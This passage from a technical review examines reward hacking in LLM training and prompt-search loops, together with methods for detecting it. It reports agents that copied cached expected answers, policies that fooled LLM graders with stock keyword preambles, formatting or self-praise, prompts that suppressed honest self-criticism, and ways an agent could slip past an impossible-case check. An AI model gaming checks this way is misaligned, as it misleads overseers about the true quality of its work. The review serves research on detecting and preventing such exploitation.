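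It isn't always clear whether an agent has cheated on a test, either. While working on a graphics task, one agent found a small rendering program on its author's website and used it as inspiration. Adams and colleagues note that recognising a similar, solved problem is an important part of software engineering. The BAITBENCH graders also disagreed more about the task with random labels, where the evidence was in the sequence of experiments rather than the final code.

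Most of these audits depend on LLM graders themselves, although their makers checked them in various ways:

- Cursor used an agent that read each run without knowing whether it had passed. Jain gives no error rate for it, but the lower scores in the restricted set-up independently support its main finding.
- For BAITBENCH, Prasad and colleagues had a third model, GLM-5.2, grade every run again, and it found reward hacking in 59.5% of them. In a human check that focused on difficult cases, each of the two original graders agreed with people on 19 of 25.
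- UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an LLM monitor to look for cheating in cybersecurity tests. It compared the monitor with examples that people had identified and treats its results as lower bounds.
- NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that it reported, but it warns that its transcript-review tool may have missed others.

These checks catch false accusations better than missed cheating. An auditor also reads text the agent wrote, which may include a plausible excuse. In BAITBENCH, the rule against shortcuts made agents more likely to admit that a method was invalid, but they often submitted it anyway.

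### The missing experiment

None of the projects above trained a policy on both tests and an LLM grader while checking each score against an independent measure. CODESKILL comes closest, since Li and colleagues tracked the measured gain and the quality score separately. But the quality score came from the grader used in training, so its rise doesn't establish whether the policy was exploiting that grader. Teo and colleagues used both kinds of reward but didn't report separate results, and the coding experiment in GDPO used only computed rewards.

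A direct test would train three copies of the same policy, one on tests, one on the grader's score and one on both. Hidden tests would check whether the policy had exploited the training tests. To check whether it had exploited the grader, experienced developers would compare code from different stages of training without knowing which stage it came from. The developers would also need to see code that fails the hidden tests, because a policy might learn to write tidy, well-commented programs that make its errors harder to notice.

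## Search loops that keep the highest-scoring candidate

A search loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidate can exploit a grader even when no model is being trained. For example, it may pick a padded report over three others because the grader scored it highest. The candidates may also be programs or the prompts that tell an agent how to work. The loop tends to keep candidates that the grader overrates, and the errors can accumulate if it builds the next round on those candidates.

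### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose the data-analysis agent writes n reports on the same dataset and a grader scores each one. Each score is the report's true quality plus an error. True quality and error are independent and normally distributed. True quality has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.06, and the error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.08. The grader is therefore unbiased, and the score of a randomly picked report is right on average.

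The top-scoring report is different, because a positive error helps a report to win. The scores have a standard deviation of √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10, and errors account for 64% of their variance. On average, errors therefore also account for 64% of the winner's lead:

overestimate = κ × (standard deviation of errors)² ÷ (standard deviation of scores)

Here κ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives it as 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

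| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) compares this to auctions. If an item is worth the same to every bidder, the highest bid comes from whoever overestimates its value most, a problem economists call the winner's curse.

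Gao and colleagues worked out that random errors like these only slow the rise in true quality. A systematic flaw can do more harm. Suppose one report in 50 contains a padded paragraph that raises its score by 0.3 without improving its quality. The chance that a set includes at least one padded report is 8% for four reports, 28% for sixteen, and 87% for a hundred. A padded report will usually win if the set contains one, so a large search can make a rare flaw common among winners. If padded reports also tend to have weaker analysis, a larger search makes the winner worse.

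### Choosing among finished programs

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect in code generation. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then graded them itself without running them. With one program per problem, the grader's acceptance rate was 20 points higher than the true pass rate. When the loop kept the program the grader scored highest out of all 16, the gap grew to 58.8 points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

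A larger grader, Qwen3-8B, had a gap of 37.8 points on the same programs. Making it commit to its own solution before it used the candidate cut the gap to 22.7 points. The same rule raised the small grader's gap to 63.7 points because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method needs a grader that can do the task, and Zhou leaves the question of extending it to open-ended work, such as reports, for later research.

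The gap cannot exceed the share of chosen programs that are wrong, so a search over mostly correct candidates has little to exploit. This may partly explain why Scale AI's rubric grader chose well among 16 code patches.

A grader that looks accurate overall can still be poor at choosing the best response to a prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a grader on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but choosing the highest-scoring responses captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help the grader choose between responses to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and the grader gave tied scores to 67% of response pairs. In a test with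 two responses per prompt, having the grader compare them directly raised the share of the improvement captured from 21.1% to 61.2%. Developers should therefore test a grader used for selection on competing responses to the same prompt.

### Loops that build on their winners

Many loops repeat the selection, starting each round from the previous winner. Hu and Tang studied models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small set of items. Fixed code scored the answers, so the results show how much score inflation arises without an LLM grader. In the main study, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the loop selected on 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it selected on 256.

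They also tested GEPA, an optimiser in which a language model reads an agent's failures and revises its prompt. When GEPA used 16 items for selection, its scores implied a gain of 18.8 points on a task of classifying banking questions, but the real gain was 1.2 points. Stricter rules for accepting a change didn't improve whole runs. Scoring the first and latest prompts on 64 items that the loop never uses did correct the reports of progress. This removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about six points.

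In evolutionary search, high-scoring candidates become the parents of new ones, so one exploit can spread. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second agent inspects each candidate's code and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents.

Fixed scoring code has loopholes too. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a search for programs that decide what a language model discards from its working memory. One winning program kept everything, and the evaluator never checked how much had been discarded. An AlphaEvolve user quoted in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) saw a program redefine what the length of a list means. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) found that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could make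 only small edits.

### Prompts rewritten to please a grader

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) is a detailed field report on loops of this kind, some of which used a mixed reward. The loops ran for months on ten test suites, nine covering contracts and compliance and one covering code quality. In the main loop, one language model diagnosed an agent's failures, another rewrote the agent's prompt, and the loop kept changes that didn't lower the pass rate.

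The compliance suites scored each case in three ways. Code compared the agent's verdict with a human reviewer's and measured how much the text they had flagged overlapped. An LLM grader then decided whether the agent's explanation matched the reviewer's.

The grader gave too much weight to certain keywords, and the optimiser exploited this by making the agent begin every explanation with a stock preamble full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change. A single combined score would have made this look like a large improvement.

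In another case, the fault was in the code that read the scores. An early loop for tuning the code-quality grader replaced the grader's whole rubric with a placeholder. The grader then returned prose without scores, and the parser silently recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human scores than the grader's earlier scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop therefore promoted the prompt with the placeholder, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

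A wrong reference label did more lasting harm. A script that imported the reviewers' decisions had marked an agreement as compliant even though the agreement lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly pointed out the omission, but the grader counted this as a mistake, so the loop deleted the tax rules from the prompt. The agent's score then rose because it no longer flagged the missing clauses.

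Some agents scored 100% on six suites without a better prompt, because they found cached results from earlier evaluations on disk and copied the expected answers. After Wahi removed the files and the agents' file access, scores on those suites ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

### Six rounds of grader calibration

Wahi also tried to improve the accuracy of the code-quality grader, which scored tidy code too high. One service never released the memory it used, so it would crash under sustained load. The grader gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while an expert gave it 1. In another case, the grader's response mentioned that a library silently discarded every error and approvingly described this as defensive.

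| Round | Change to the grader's prompt | Exact agreement with reference scores | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Cap on scores for memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Cap on scores for unclosed subscriptions | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

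Wahi concludes that rewriting the rubric reached a plateau and that only a constraint on the order of the output helped. The evidence is thin. Scores matched the reference exactly on 25 of 54 code directories in the first round and 28 in the last. For 39 of the 54, the reference scores came from a model that Wahi had tuned to match human scores on the other 15.

Putting the explanation before the score takes almost no extra effort and is worth trying, but it may not make a grader harder to exploit. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues had graders reason first and took a majority vote, one grader accepted more near-empty answers than before.

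Selection also inflated the calibration result. Wahi tuned the grader's prompt on 15 directories, where it reached 80% agreement, but the same prompt reached only 51.9% on all 54.

### Fixed checks that overrule the grader

Wahi responded by keeping LLM graders but taking away their final say. A proposed change to a prompt now goes through four steps:

1. One model diagnoses the failures and another drafts a change. Neither has any tools, so they can't apply the change or look for cached answers.
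2. Fixed checks reject the change if it adds more than one example, edits too many instructions, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format.
3. An LLM grader reviews what code can't check, such as whether a new rule is generally valid or merely memorises a test case. It can reject a change, but it can't save one that has failed a fixed check.
4. A coordinating agent applies the change and reruns the training cases. If the pass rate falls, it restores the old prompt.

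No component both proposes and applies a change. The second step works like a gate in training and uses very few tokens. In one run, diagnosing, drafting and reviewing used about 15,000 tokens, while running the test suite used about 45 million.

For suites with at least 20 cases, the coordinator sets some aside before the loop starts and never changes the split. The models that diagnose and draft changes never see the held-out cases, and the coordinator reads only the overall pass rate on them. If the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on the held-out cases, the system warns of overfitting.

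Wahi also plants a case that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score now triggers an investigation. The idea came from a faulty test case that required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. The agents that copied answers passed it, which revealed the copying. This check can detect the use of leaked answers even if nobody knows how they leaked, but it would not have caught the stock preamble. An agent could also evade it by failing the impossible case on purpose.

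### Thirteen rejections and reversions

Over about 50 iterations, Wahi recorded 13 occasions on which the safeguards rejected or reversed something:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed the impossible case | 1 |

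In the first row, the LLM grader had approved all six changes, but one of them cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the cases revealed this harm, which the grader had missed when it read the text.

Some of the other entries are weaker evidence about the safeguards. Both rejections for too many examples happened because the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples while the check allowed one. The placeholder entry is the incident that a human audit caught after the loop had promoted the prompt, so the total seems to include a failure that the automatic checks didn't stop.

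The final step still depends on an LLM grader, which decides whether each case in the contract suites passes. A change that gets the grader's approval without being a real improvement can therefore raise the pass rate and be kept. The grader tends to rank trivial faults above serious ones and rejects correct explanations that use different words, and Wahi lists both problems as unsolved. The remedy for leniency is partial, and Wahi hasn't measured its effect. The optimiser also gets up to three attempts to pass the reviewing grader and retains its objections, so it may learn to get approval without improving the change.

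All of this evidence comes from one author, one family of models and single runs, mostly on suites of fewer than 20 cases. There is no comparison with a similar loop without the safeguards. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones. Wahi regards this as good evidence of real improvement, but 10.5 points is only two cases, and rerunning a suite could change the result by one case. The individual failures are more convincing than these totals because the prompts and logs show how each one happened, though not how common such failures are.

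### A grader as the only measure of fitness

In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite, that a search can rely entirely on an LLM grader if the grader checks specific requirements instead of giving an overall impression. Their system, MADE, first splits a task into requirements. GPT-4.1-nano then writes four solutions, and GPT-4o marks each requirement as met or not. A solution's fitness is the share of requirements it meets. The best solutions become parents, GPT-4o's comments guide the revisions, and the cycle runs three times.

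| Test | Starting point | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| DevAI (software projects), requirements met | 48.5% | 61.9% |
| DevAI, tasks fully solved | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| InfoBench (complex instructions), hard set, all constraints met | 72% | 95% |
| BigGen (reasoning and other abilities), score out of 5 | 4.28 | 4.90 |
| MatPlotBench (charts), score out of 100 | 46.2 | 59.9 |

The starting point for DevAI is the best of the first four solutions, and for the other tests it is a single answer from a model working alone.

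On BigGen and MatPlotBench, the grader that guided the search also gave the final scores. Those scores would probably rise whether the search improved the work or exploited the grader. The MatPlotBench scores are more reliable because the grader compared each chart with a reference image. On DevAI, the programs met more requirements, but the number of fully solved tasks fell from two to one out of 55. A drop of one task is too small to show harm, but the results don't suggest that meeting more requirements produced more finished software.

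Zhao, Yang and colleagues support their claim of stable progress by testing the grader's consistency. Agreement between repeated scores was 0.933 when they added noise to the charts and 0.895 when they made the grader's output more random, where 1 is perfect agreement. These tests don't rule out reward hacking, because a grader that always makes the same exploitable mistake is also consistent.

Some of the improvement is probably real. On InfoBench, answers became slightly shorter as their scores rose, so padding can't explain the gain. When the loop passed on GPT-4o's score without its comments, the MatPlotBench result fell from 59.9 to 54.3, which suggests that the comments helped. The search also tried only about a dozen candidates per task, so there was little opportunity to find flaws in the grader.

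Specific requirements don't remove the danger in longer searches. Wahi's grader also had a narrow task, judging whether two explanations matched, and the optimiser still found keywords that produced a yes.

### Exploits written in plain language

A prompt optimiser produces ordinary text, which a developer can read and edit. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) tested whether this makes exploits easier to spot than in a model trained by reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA to optimise prompts for Qwen3-30B-A3B on three deliberately flawed rewards, and also trained the model itself on those rewards. The last column gives the hacking rate with the highest-scoring prompts, counting only cases in which hacking was possible.

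| Environment | Behaviour that the flawed reward favours | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Choosing a wrong answer that a hint in the question points to | 94–100%, depending on the hint |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Agreeing with the delusions of users who trust AI | 92% |
| Word Chain | Leaving out criticism of its own answer | 92% |

Word Chain is the task closest to a report scored by an LLM grader. The model connects two words through a series of common phrases, then lists reasons why each link might be invalid. The grader reads the whole response and gives no reward if it judges any link invalid, so the model can lose its reward by listing honest doubts. The best prompt told the model to call every link valid and never express doubt. It earned an average reward of 0.63 but a true reward of only 0.24. The true reward was the average of a score for the chain without commentary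 and a score for genuine self-criticism.

Most runs were less successful at hacking. In Word Chain, the average hacking rate was 47% when the optimiser had no examples from a trained model to copy. The optimising models also seemed unlikely to suggest exploits until Biddulph and Carroll explicitly asked for them.

Nobody can read a strategy directly from a model's weights, so GPT-5 searched the trained models' written reasoning, as well as the optimised prompts, for a description of the exploit. In Word Chain, among prompts and models that hacked often, it found one in 93% of cases for prompts from optimisers that were looking for exploits, 32% for ordinary optimised prompts (based on a single run), and 1% for the trained models' reasoning.

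The comparison favours prompts because Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning. They expect complex coding exploits to be about as easy to spot in reasoning as in prompts. They also estimate that in Targeted Sycophancy, using Claude Opus 5 instead of GPT-5 as the monitor would raise detection in the reasoning of the most frequent hackers from 45% to about 75%, which is still below the figure for prompts.

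Deleting the offending instructions helped much more when the editor had a description of the exploit. In Word Chain, a language model with that description edited the prompts, and the hacking rate fell from 47.0% to 24.7%. When the model had only a general definition of reward hacking, the rate fell only to 43.4%. It didn't flag an instruction to omit the critique, because it hadn't been told that the task required one. Anyone reviewing an optimised prompt should therefore read the task alongside it.

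A few prompts encouraged hacking without describing it. One called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it copy the answer from the script more often.

Optimising a prompt against a reward before training on it can expose exploits with relatively few model calls. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many in these experiments. Finding no exploits this way is only weak evidence that the reward is safe, because in two of the three environments no prompt earned as much reward as the trained models did. Training may therefore find exploits that the prompt optimiser misses.

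## Detecting exploitation while a run is under way

During training, a policy can learn to exploit a flaw that even a careful audit beforehand missed. To catch this, a developer should log each component of the reward separately, because the total can rise while one component falls.

### A rising total can hide a falling part

Suppose the developer of the data-analysis agent tests it every 50 steps on the same datasets, none of which appear in training. The averages might look like this:

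| Step | Accuracy (A) | Grader's score (J) | Total (0.7A + 0.3J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.640 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.672 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.690 |
| 150 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.707 |
| 200 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.714 |
| 250 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.718 |

The total reward rises at every check, but accuracy stops improving after step 50 and ends below its starting value. By step 250, the drop in accuracy has lowered the total by 0.021, and the increase in the grader's score has raised it by 0.099.

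Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes small experiments in which the company trained Llama-3.2-1B on short writing tasks with a two-part reward of this kind. Code checked explicit requirements, such as the number of sentences, and added a bonus for a word the prompt never asked for, such as "silver". Prime Intellect recommends inspecting the other part of a reward whenever the visible part suddenly drops.

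However, exploitation can spread without a drop in the task score. When the task score was the average of all the checks, it rose from 0.67 to 0.95, yet by step 58 half of the responses contained the planted word. When the task was so easy that its score was perfect from the start, half of the responses contained the word at around step 50.

The spread of each reward component within a group is also worth logging. In Prime Intellect's runs, the variance of the bonus peaked within two steps of the word's takeover. This is true almost by definition, because Prime Intellect dates the takeover to the point where the word passes one half, and the variance of a pass/fail score is p(1 − p), where p is the share that pass, which is highest when p is one half. The rise in variance over the preceding 20 steps or so is a more useful warning. A grader's scores can also spread out because some reports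 really are better, so a developer who sees such a rise should read the reports before drawing conclusions.

Rubric items need their own curves too. In the research-plan study, feasibility declined before the overall scores diverged at step 120.

### A jump in one of 16 runs

In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) describes finding an exploit by accident while comparing rewards for reasoning models. Su used GRPO to train four models on four mixtures of tasks: one all mathematics, one all HotpotQA (a set of general-knowledge questions), and two that combined both with a small share of questions the model should decline to answer. Code scored the mathematics answers, and GPT-4o scored the HotpotQA answers by comparing them with the correct ones.

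Fifteen of the 16 runs looked normal. In the other, which trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, the share of SimpleQA answers that GPT-4o marked correct began to climb at around step 400 and rose from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps. SimpleQA's short factual questions were not used in training, so a small model had little opportunity to learn the answers. But GPT-4o graded this test as well, and new questions don't protect against an exploit that works on the same grader.

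Su's diagnosis can serve as a procedure for other runs:

1. **Compare the verdicts with known answers.** On 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. For the untrained model, the figures were 5.3% and 8.0%. (Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the peak of the training curve.)

2. **Grade the same answers again.** Five gradings gave between 32.0% and 34.0%, and at least 95% of the answers got the same verdict every time. Random grading errors therefore couldn't explain the gap.

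3. **Look for what changed in the text.** On HotpotQA, 59% of the model's answers had headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run. Invented sections of "key context" appeared in 55%, compared with at most 13% elsewhere.

4. **Add the suspected feature to other models' answers.** GPT-4o reformatted them with headers and bullet points, under instructions to keep the content the same. Their scores rose by 7 to 13 points. When GPT-5 did the reformatting, they rose by 12 to 17.

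The exploiting model's score fell in three of the four reformatting tests, probably because its answers already had the formatting that GPT-4o favoured. In the fourth, it rose by 10 points, about as much as the other models' scores did.

The last step depends on how faithfully the answers were rewritten. Su doesn't report how many reformatted answers contained the reference answer, so GPT-4o or GPT-5 may have corrected a few while reformatting them. This doesn't affect the comparison in the first step.

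### Why the case doesn't show that mixing protects

The run in which exploitation occurred used only a judged reward. Runs that trained the same model on mathematics and HotpotQA together showed no jump. In one of them, GPT-4o marked 4.7% of the model's SimpleQA answers correct, while 10.0% contained the reference. The computed tasks may have prevented exploitation, but this comparison does not establish that they did.

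One exploiting run isn't enough to establish that training on a mix of tasks made a difference. Twelve of the 16 runs included HotpotQA, and four of those trained on nothing else. The exploiting run was one of these four, but if mixing made no difference and exactly one of the 12 runs went wrong, that would happen a third of the time. The other three models trained only on HotpotQA stayed normal without any mathematics.

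Mixing the data may also have only delayed the exploit. HotpotQA made up 40% or 45% of the mixed data, so the mixed runs would have needed roughly 900 to 1,000 steps to cover as many graded questions as the exploiting run did in 400. A fair test would repeat each condition several times and match the number of graded answers.

Even a positive result would be weak evidence about the running example, because Su's mixtures used only one kind of reward for each task. The policy therefore never traded a computed score against a judged one within a single response.

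Su later replaced the grader's long prompt with a five-line one and has seen no reward hacking in many runs since. But 11 of the 12 runs with the old prompt had looked normal too, so this is weak evidence that the new prompt is safer.

### Checking work with a known result

Matching answers against a reference takes almost no compute and doesn't rely on another grader. But it can miss a correct answer in different words, or accept a wrong one that mentions the right name. It also needs known answers, which most reports lack. A developer can create some by including datasets with planted findings and known flaws, and can then track how often the grader credits a report that gets them wrong.

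Comparing graders' acceptance rates with accuracy computed by code can reveal exploitation, as Haosen Wang (2026) shows in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school mathematics against graders that never saw the correct answers, while code tracked accuracy separately. Across 12 pairings of policy and grader, average accuracy never rose by more than 0.04, but acceptance of held-out answers rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 grader, the smaller policy's acceptance rate rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while its accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25.

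Accuracy can stay flat even when the grader is not at fault. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 0.054, but the 0.5-billion-parameter policy made no detectable gain. The smaller policy might not have improved under any reward in a run that short. Developers can use a control run like this to check whether the training recipe can produce an improvement at all.

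Accuracy on the training samples can overstate progress. It rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, in one case from 0.23 to 0.47. In that pairing, accuracy on held-out problems, where the policy always gave its most likely answer, started and ended at 0.33. In the four pairings that Haosen Wang examined, training had mostly made the sampling less random. Progress checks should therefore use fixed problems and fixed sampling settings.

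Many of the wrong answers that graders accepted would also pass a check for odd formatting. A 7-billion-parameter grader accepted an answer that was correct until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. In one pairing, the answers that fooled the grader averaged 186 tokens and the rest averaged 183, so a length monitor would not have flagged them.

### A reference grader from another family

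When tasks have no known answers, the usual check is a stronger grader from a different developer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the policy's answers to a separate set of questions.

On medical questions, Claude's and GPT-4o-mini's scores both rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, Claude's score peaked near step 200 and had fallen more than 21 points by step 600.

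The size of the gap between the graders' scores is weak evidence of reward hacking, since one grader may be more lenient. A constant difference in leniency would shift one curve up or down, but it couldn't make one fall while the other rises. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore treat this divergence as the sign of reward hacking. They acknowledge one other possibility, that the reference grader's errors change as the policy's style changes.

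Claude cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. If the training grader scores 512 reports per step, it scores 10,240 between checks that are 20 steps apart. Having the reference grader score 300 reports at each check would cost as much as 6,000 training scores and add about 59% to the grading bill. Scoring 100 reports instead would add about 20% but make the curve noisier.

A reference grader is useful even if it is no more accurate than the training grader, because the policy has never trained against it. When Mahmoud and colleagues checked their graders against human experts, the individual reference graders had F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3, and the stronger of the two training graders had about 80.

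### Errors that graders share

Two graders from different companies may still make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli estimated how many independent opinions the panel was worth:

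effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. At the same correlation, a panel of three would be worth about 1.7 votes.

All nine graders were wrong at once on 5.1% of the items. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent graders of similar accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. The exact numbers won't apply to rubric grading, because judging the relation between two sentences is very different from marking a rubric and people disagree on some of these items.

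Different automated graders can make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that using graders from different model families with the same prompt doesn't make their errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that LLM graders repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated grader.

In experiments with planted biases, Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a policy that learned to praise itself. It scored 23.7 on a strict test of instruction-following, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bias. But it did better than that policy on Arena-Hard, a general test with an LLM grader, scoring 10.5 against 8.5. They suspect that this grader also rewarded some of the learned habits, which would be a case of shared bias.

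Changing the reference grader's prompt may help a little, but giving it different evidence should help more. A reference grader that can rerun the agent's code has information that the training grader lacks, while another model reading the same report can only judge the same text. Some comparisons should also omit the rubric, because a reference grader that follows the same incomplete rubric as the training grader will miss the same problems.

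### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also developed the self-internalization gap, a measure that needs no second grader. It tracks how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble the ones it would give if it could see the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy answers 300 prompts ten times each with the rubric in its instructions. It then calculates how probable those same answers are with and without the rubric. The gap is

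average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the averages are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as likely without the rubric as with it. The gap should move towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric without being shown it.

In the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the reference panel's score during training was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that rise for most of a run will easily correlate highly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked, meaning it came closest to zero, within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. With the weak grader, both peaks came in mid-training, but the training reward was still rising at or near the end.

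Three policies of different sizes, all trained on medical prompts with the weak grader, gave similar results. The gap and the panel score peaked at the same checkpoint for the two smaller policies, and the gap peaked 75 steps before the panel score for the largest. Stopping when the gap peaked would have lowered the final panel score by at most 0.13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the highest training reward.

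The method depends on the rubric-guided answers staying good throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel score these answers in both weak-grader runs. The scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, well above those of the policy's ordinary answers.

Each check requires 3,000 new answers and two probability calculations per answer, but no calls to outside models. The developer also needs access to the policy's token probabilities, which rules out some commercial training services.

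The main weakness of this measure is that it can't detect when the rubric is incomplete, so a policy that follows such a rubric ever more closely appears to be doing well. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept improving until the end, even though the reference graders preferred the untrained model's answers once they no longer had the rubric. Nobody has tested the measure on a mixed reward, where the policy may improve in ways that the rubric doesn't mention.

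### Finding the exploit in the training logs

A log of the policy's outputs and scores may be enough to find an exploit, even without a second grader. To test this, Wang, Hao and colleagues needed runs in which they knew when exploitation had begun. They model a grader's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

Nobody can see the three parts separately in a real run, so the experiment used a planted bias of known size. A second grader added 0.5 to the normal score if it found the planted feature.

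Exploitation occurred in six of the eight runs, half on instruction-following and half on medical questions. The researchers marked its start as the step when the bonus had noticeably inflated the average score and the feature had become common among the top-scoring responses. Because the exact step depends on the thresholds for these two conditions, they tried 12 pairs and used the step that came up most often.

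Several detectors then received the logs without the score breakdown. The most accurate was an agent that could count features, run its own analysis and choose which steps to read. A simpler monitor read three responses and their reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Planted feature | Task | Exploitation began | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Medical | 68 | 75 | Missed |
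| Certain words | Medical | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| Certain words | Instructions | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Rigid format | Instructions | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 454 | Missed |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The agent's estimates of when exploitation began were off by an average of 20 steps. Most of the error came from the format run, where exploitation emerged so gradually that its start ranged from step 301 to step 443, depending on the threshold. The agent cost about five cents per run and the simple monitor less than one cent. Showing the simple monitor the scores didn't help, and it still missed three runs.

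These results are less useful for monitoring a live run than they look. The agent read complete logs, including hundreds of steps in which the exploit was obvious, so the test measured how well it could identify when an exploit began after the run had ended. All six logs contained exploitation, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The agent also sometimes found roughly the right step for the wrong reason, as when it described the blessings as padding with commentary. The planted features were also easy to see in the text, unlike a wrong sum in an otherwise sound solution.

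The agent's method works for people too. The agent compared early and late high-scoring responses to find a candidate feature, counted that feature at widely spaced checkpoints, and then looked closely at the part of the run where it became common. Skipping the middle of the run leads to large errors. In an exploratory trial, an agent that compared only the first and last checkpoints put the start of the certain-words exploit at step 631 instead of 116.

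People can recognise a feature fairly reliably once they know to look for it. Five of the researchers labelled 120 responses without knowing which stage of training each came from, and at least four of them agreed on 84%.

### When to stop the run

No published study has tested a complete stopping rule for a mixed reward. The following rule combines the signals above, and its thresholds are starting points.

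| What to check | How often | When to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Each reward component and rubric item, response length, and spread within groups | Every step | A judged score jumps, or the computed part keeps falling while the total rises |
| Fixed tasks with known results | Every 10 to 20 steps | The share of work that is wrong but accepted is at least five points above its starting level at two checks in a row |
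| Reference grader on fixed held-out tasks | Every 20 to 25 steps | Its score is clearly below its best at two checks in a row while the training grader's score is rising |
| People comparing early and late reports without knowing which is which | A few times per run and at every pause | They prefer the earlier reports |

Lyu and colleagues used the five-point threshold for single patterns. They checked 200 responses every ten steps, so five points equaled ten responses.

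The developer should set a numeric threshold for "clearly below" before training. One way is to sample answers from the starting policy and grade them several times on the same tasks, then set the threshold at about twice the standard deviation of the differences between those scores. Each round should use new answers, because regrading old ones misses the variation between answers from the same policy.

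Suppose the margin for the data-analysis agent is 0.02, and the reference grader gives its reports 0.46, 0.51, 0.53, 0.50, 0.47 and 0.44 at the six checks in the first table. (Those checks are 50 steps apart, farther apart than the rule recommends.) At steps 150 and 200, the score is more than 0.02 below its best, so training pauses at step 200, although the total reward is still rising. If the developer ignored the rule and continued to step 250, the total with the reference score in place of J would be 0.601, compared with 0.628 before training.

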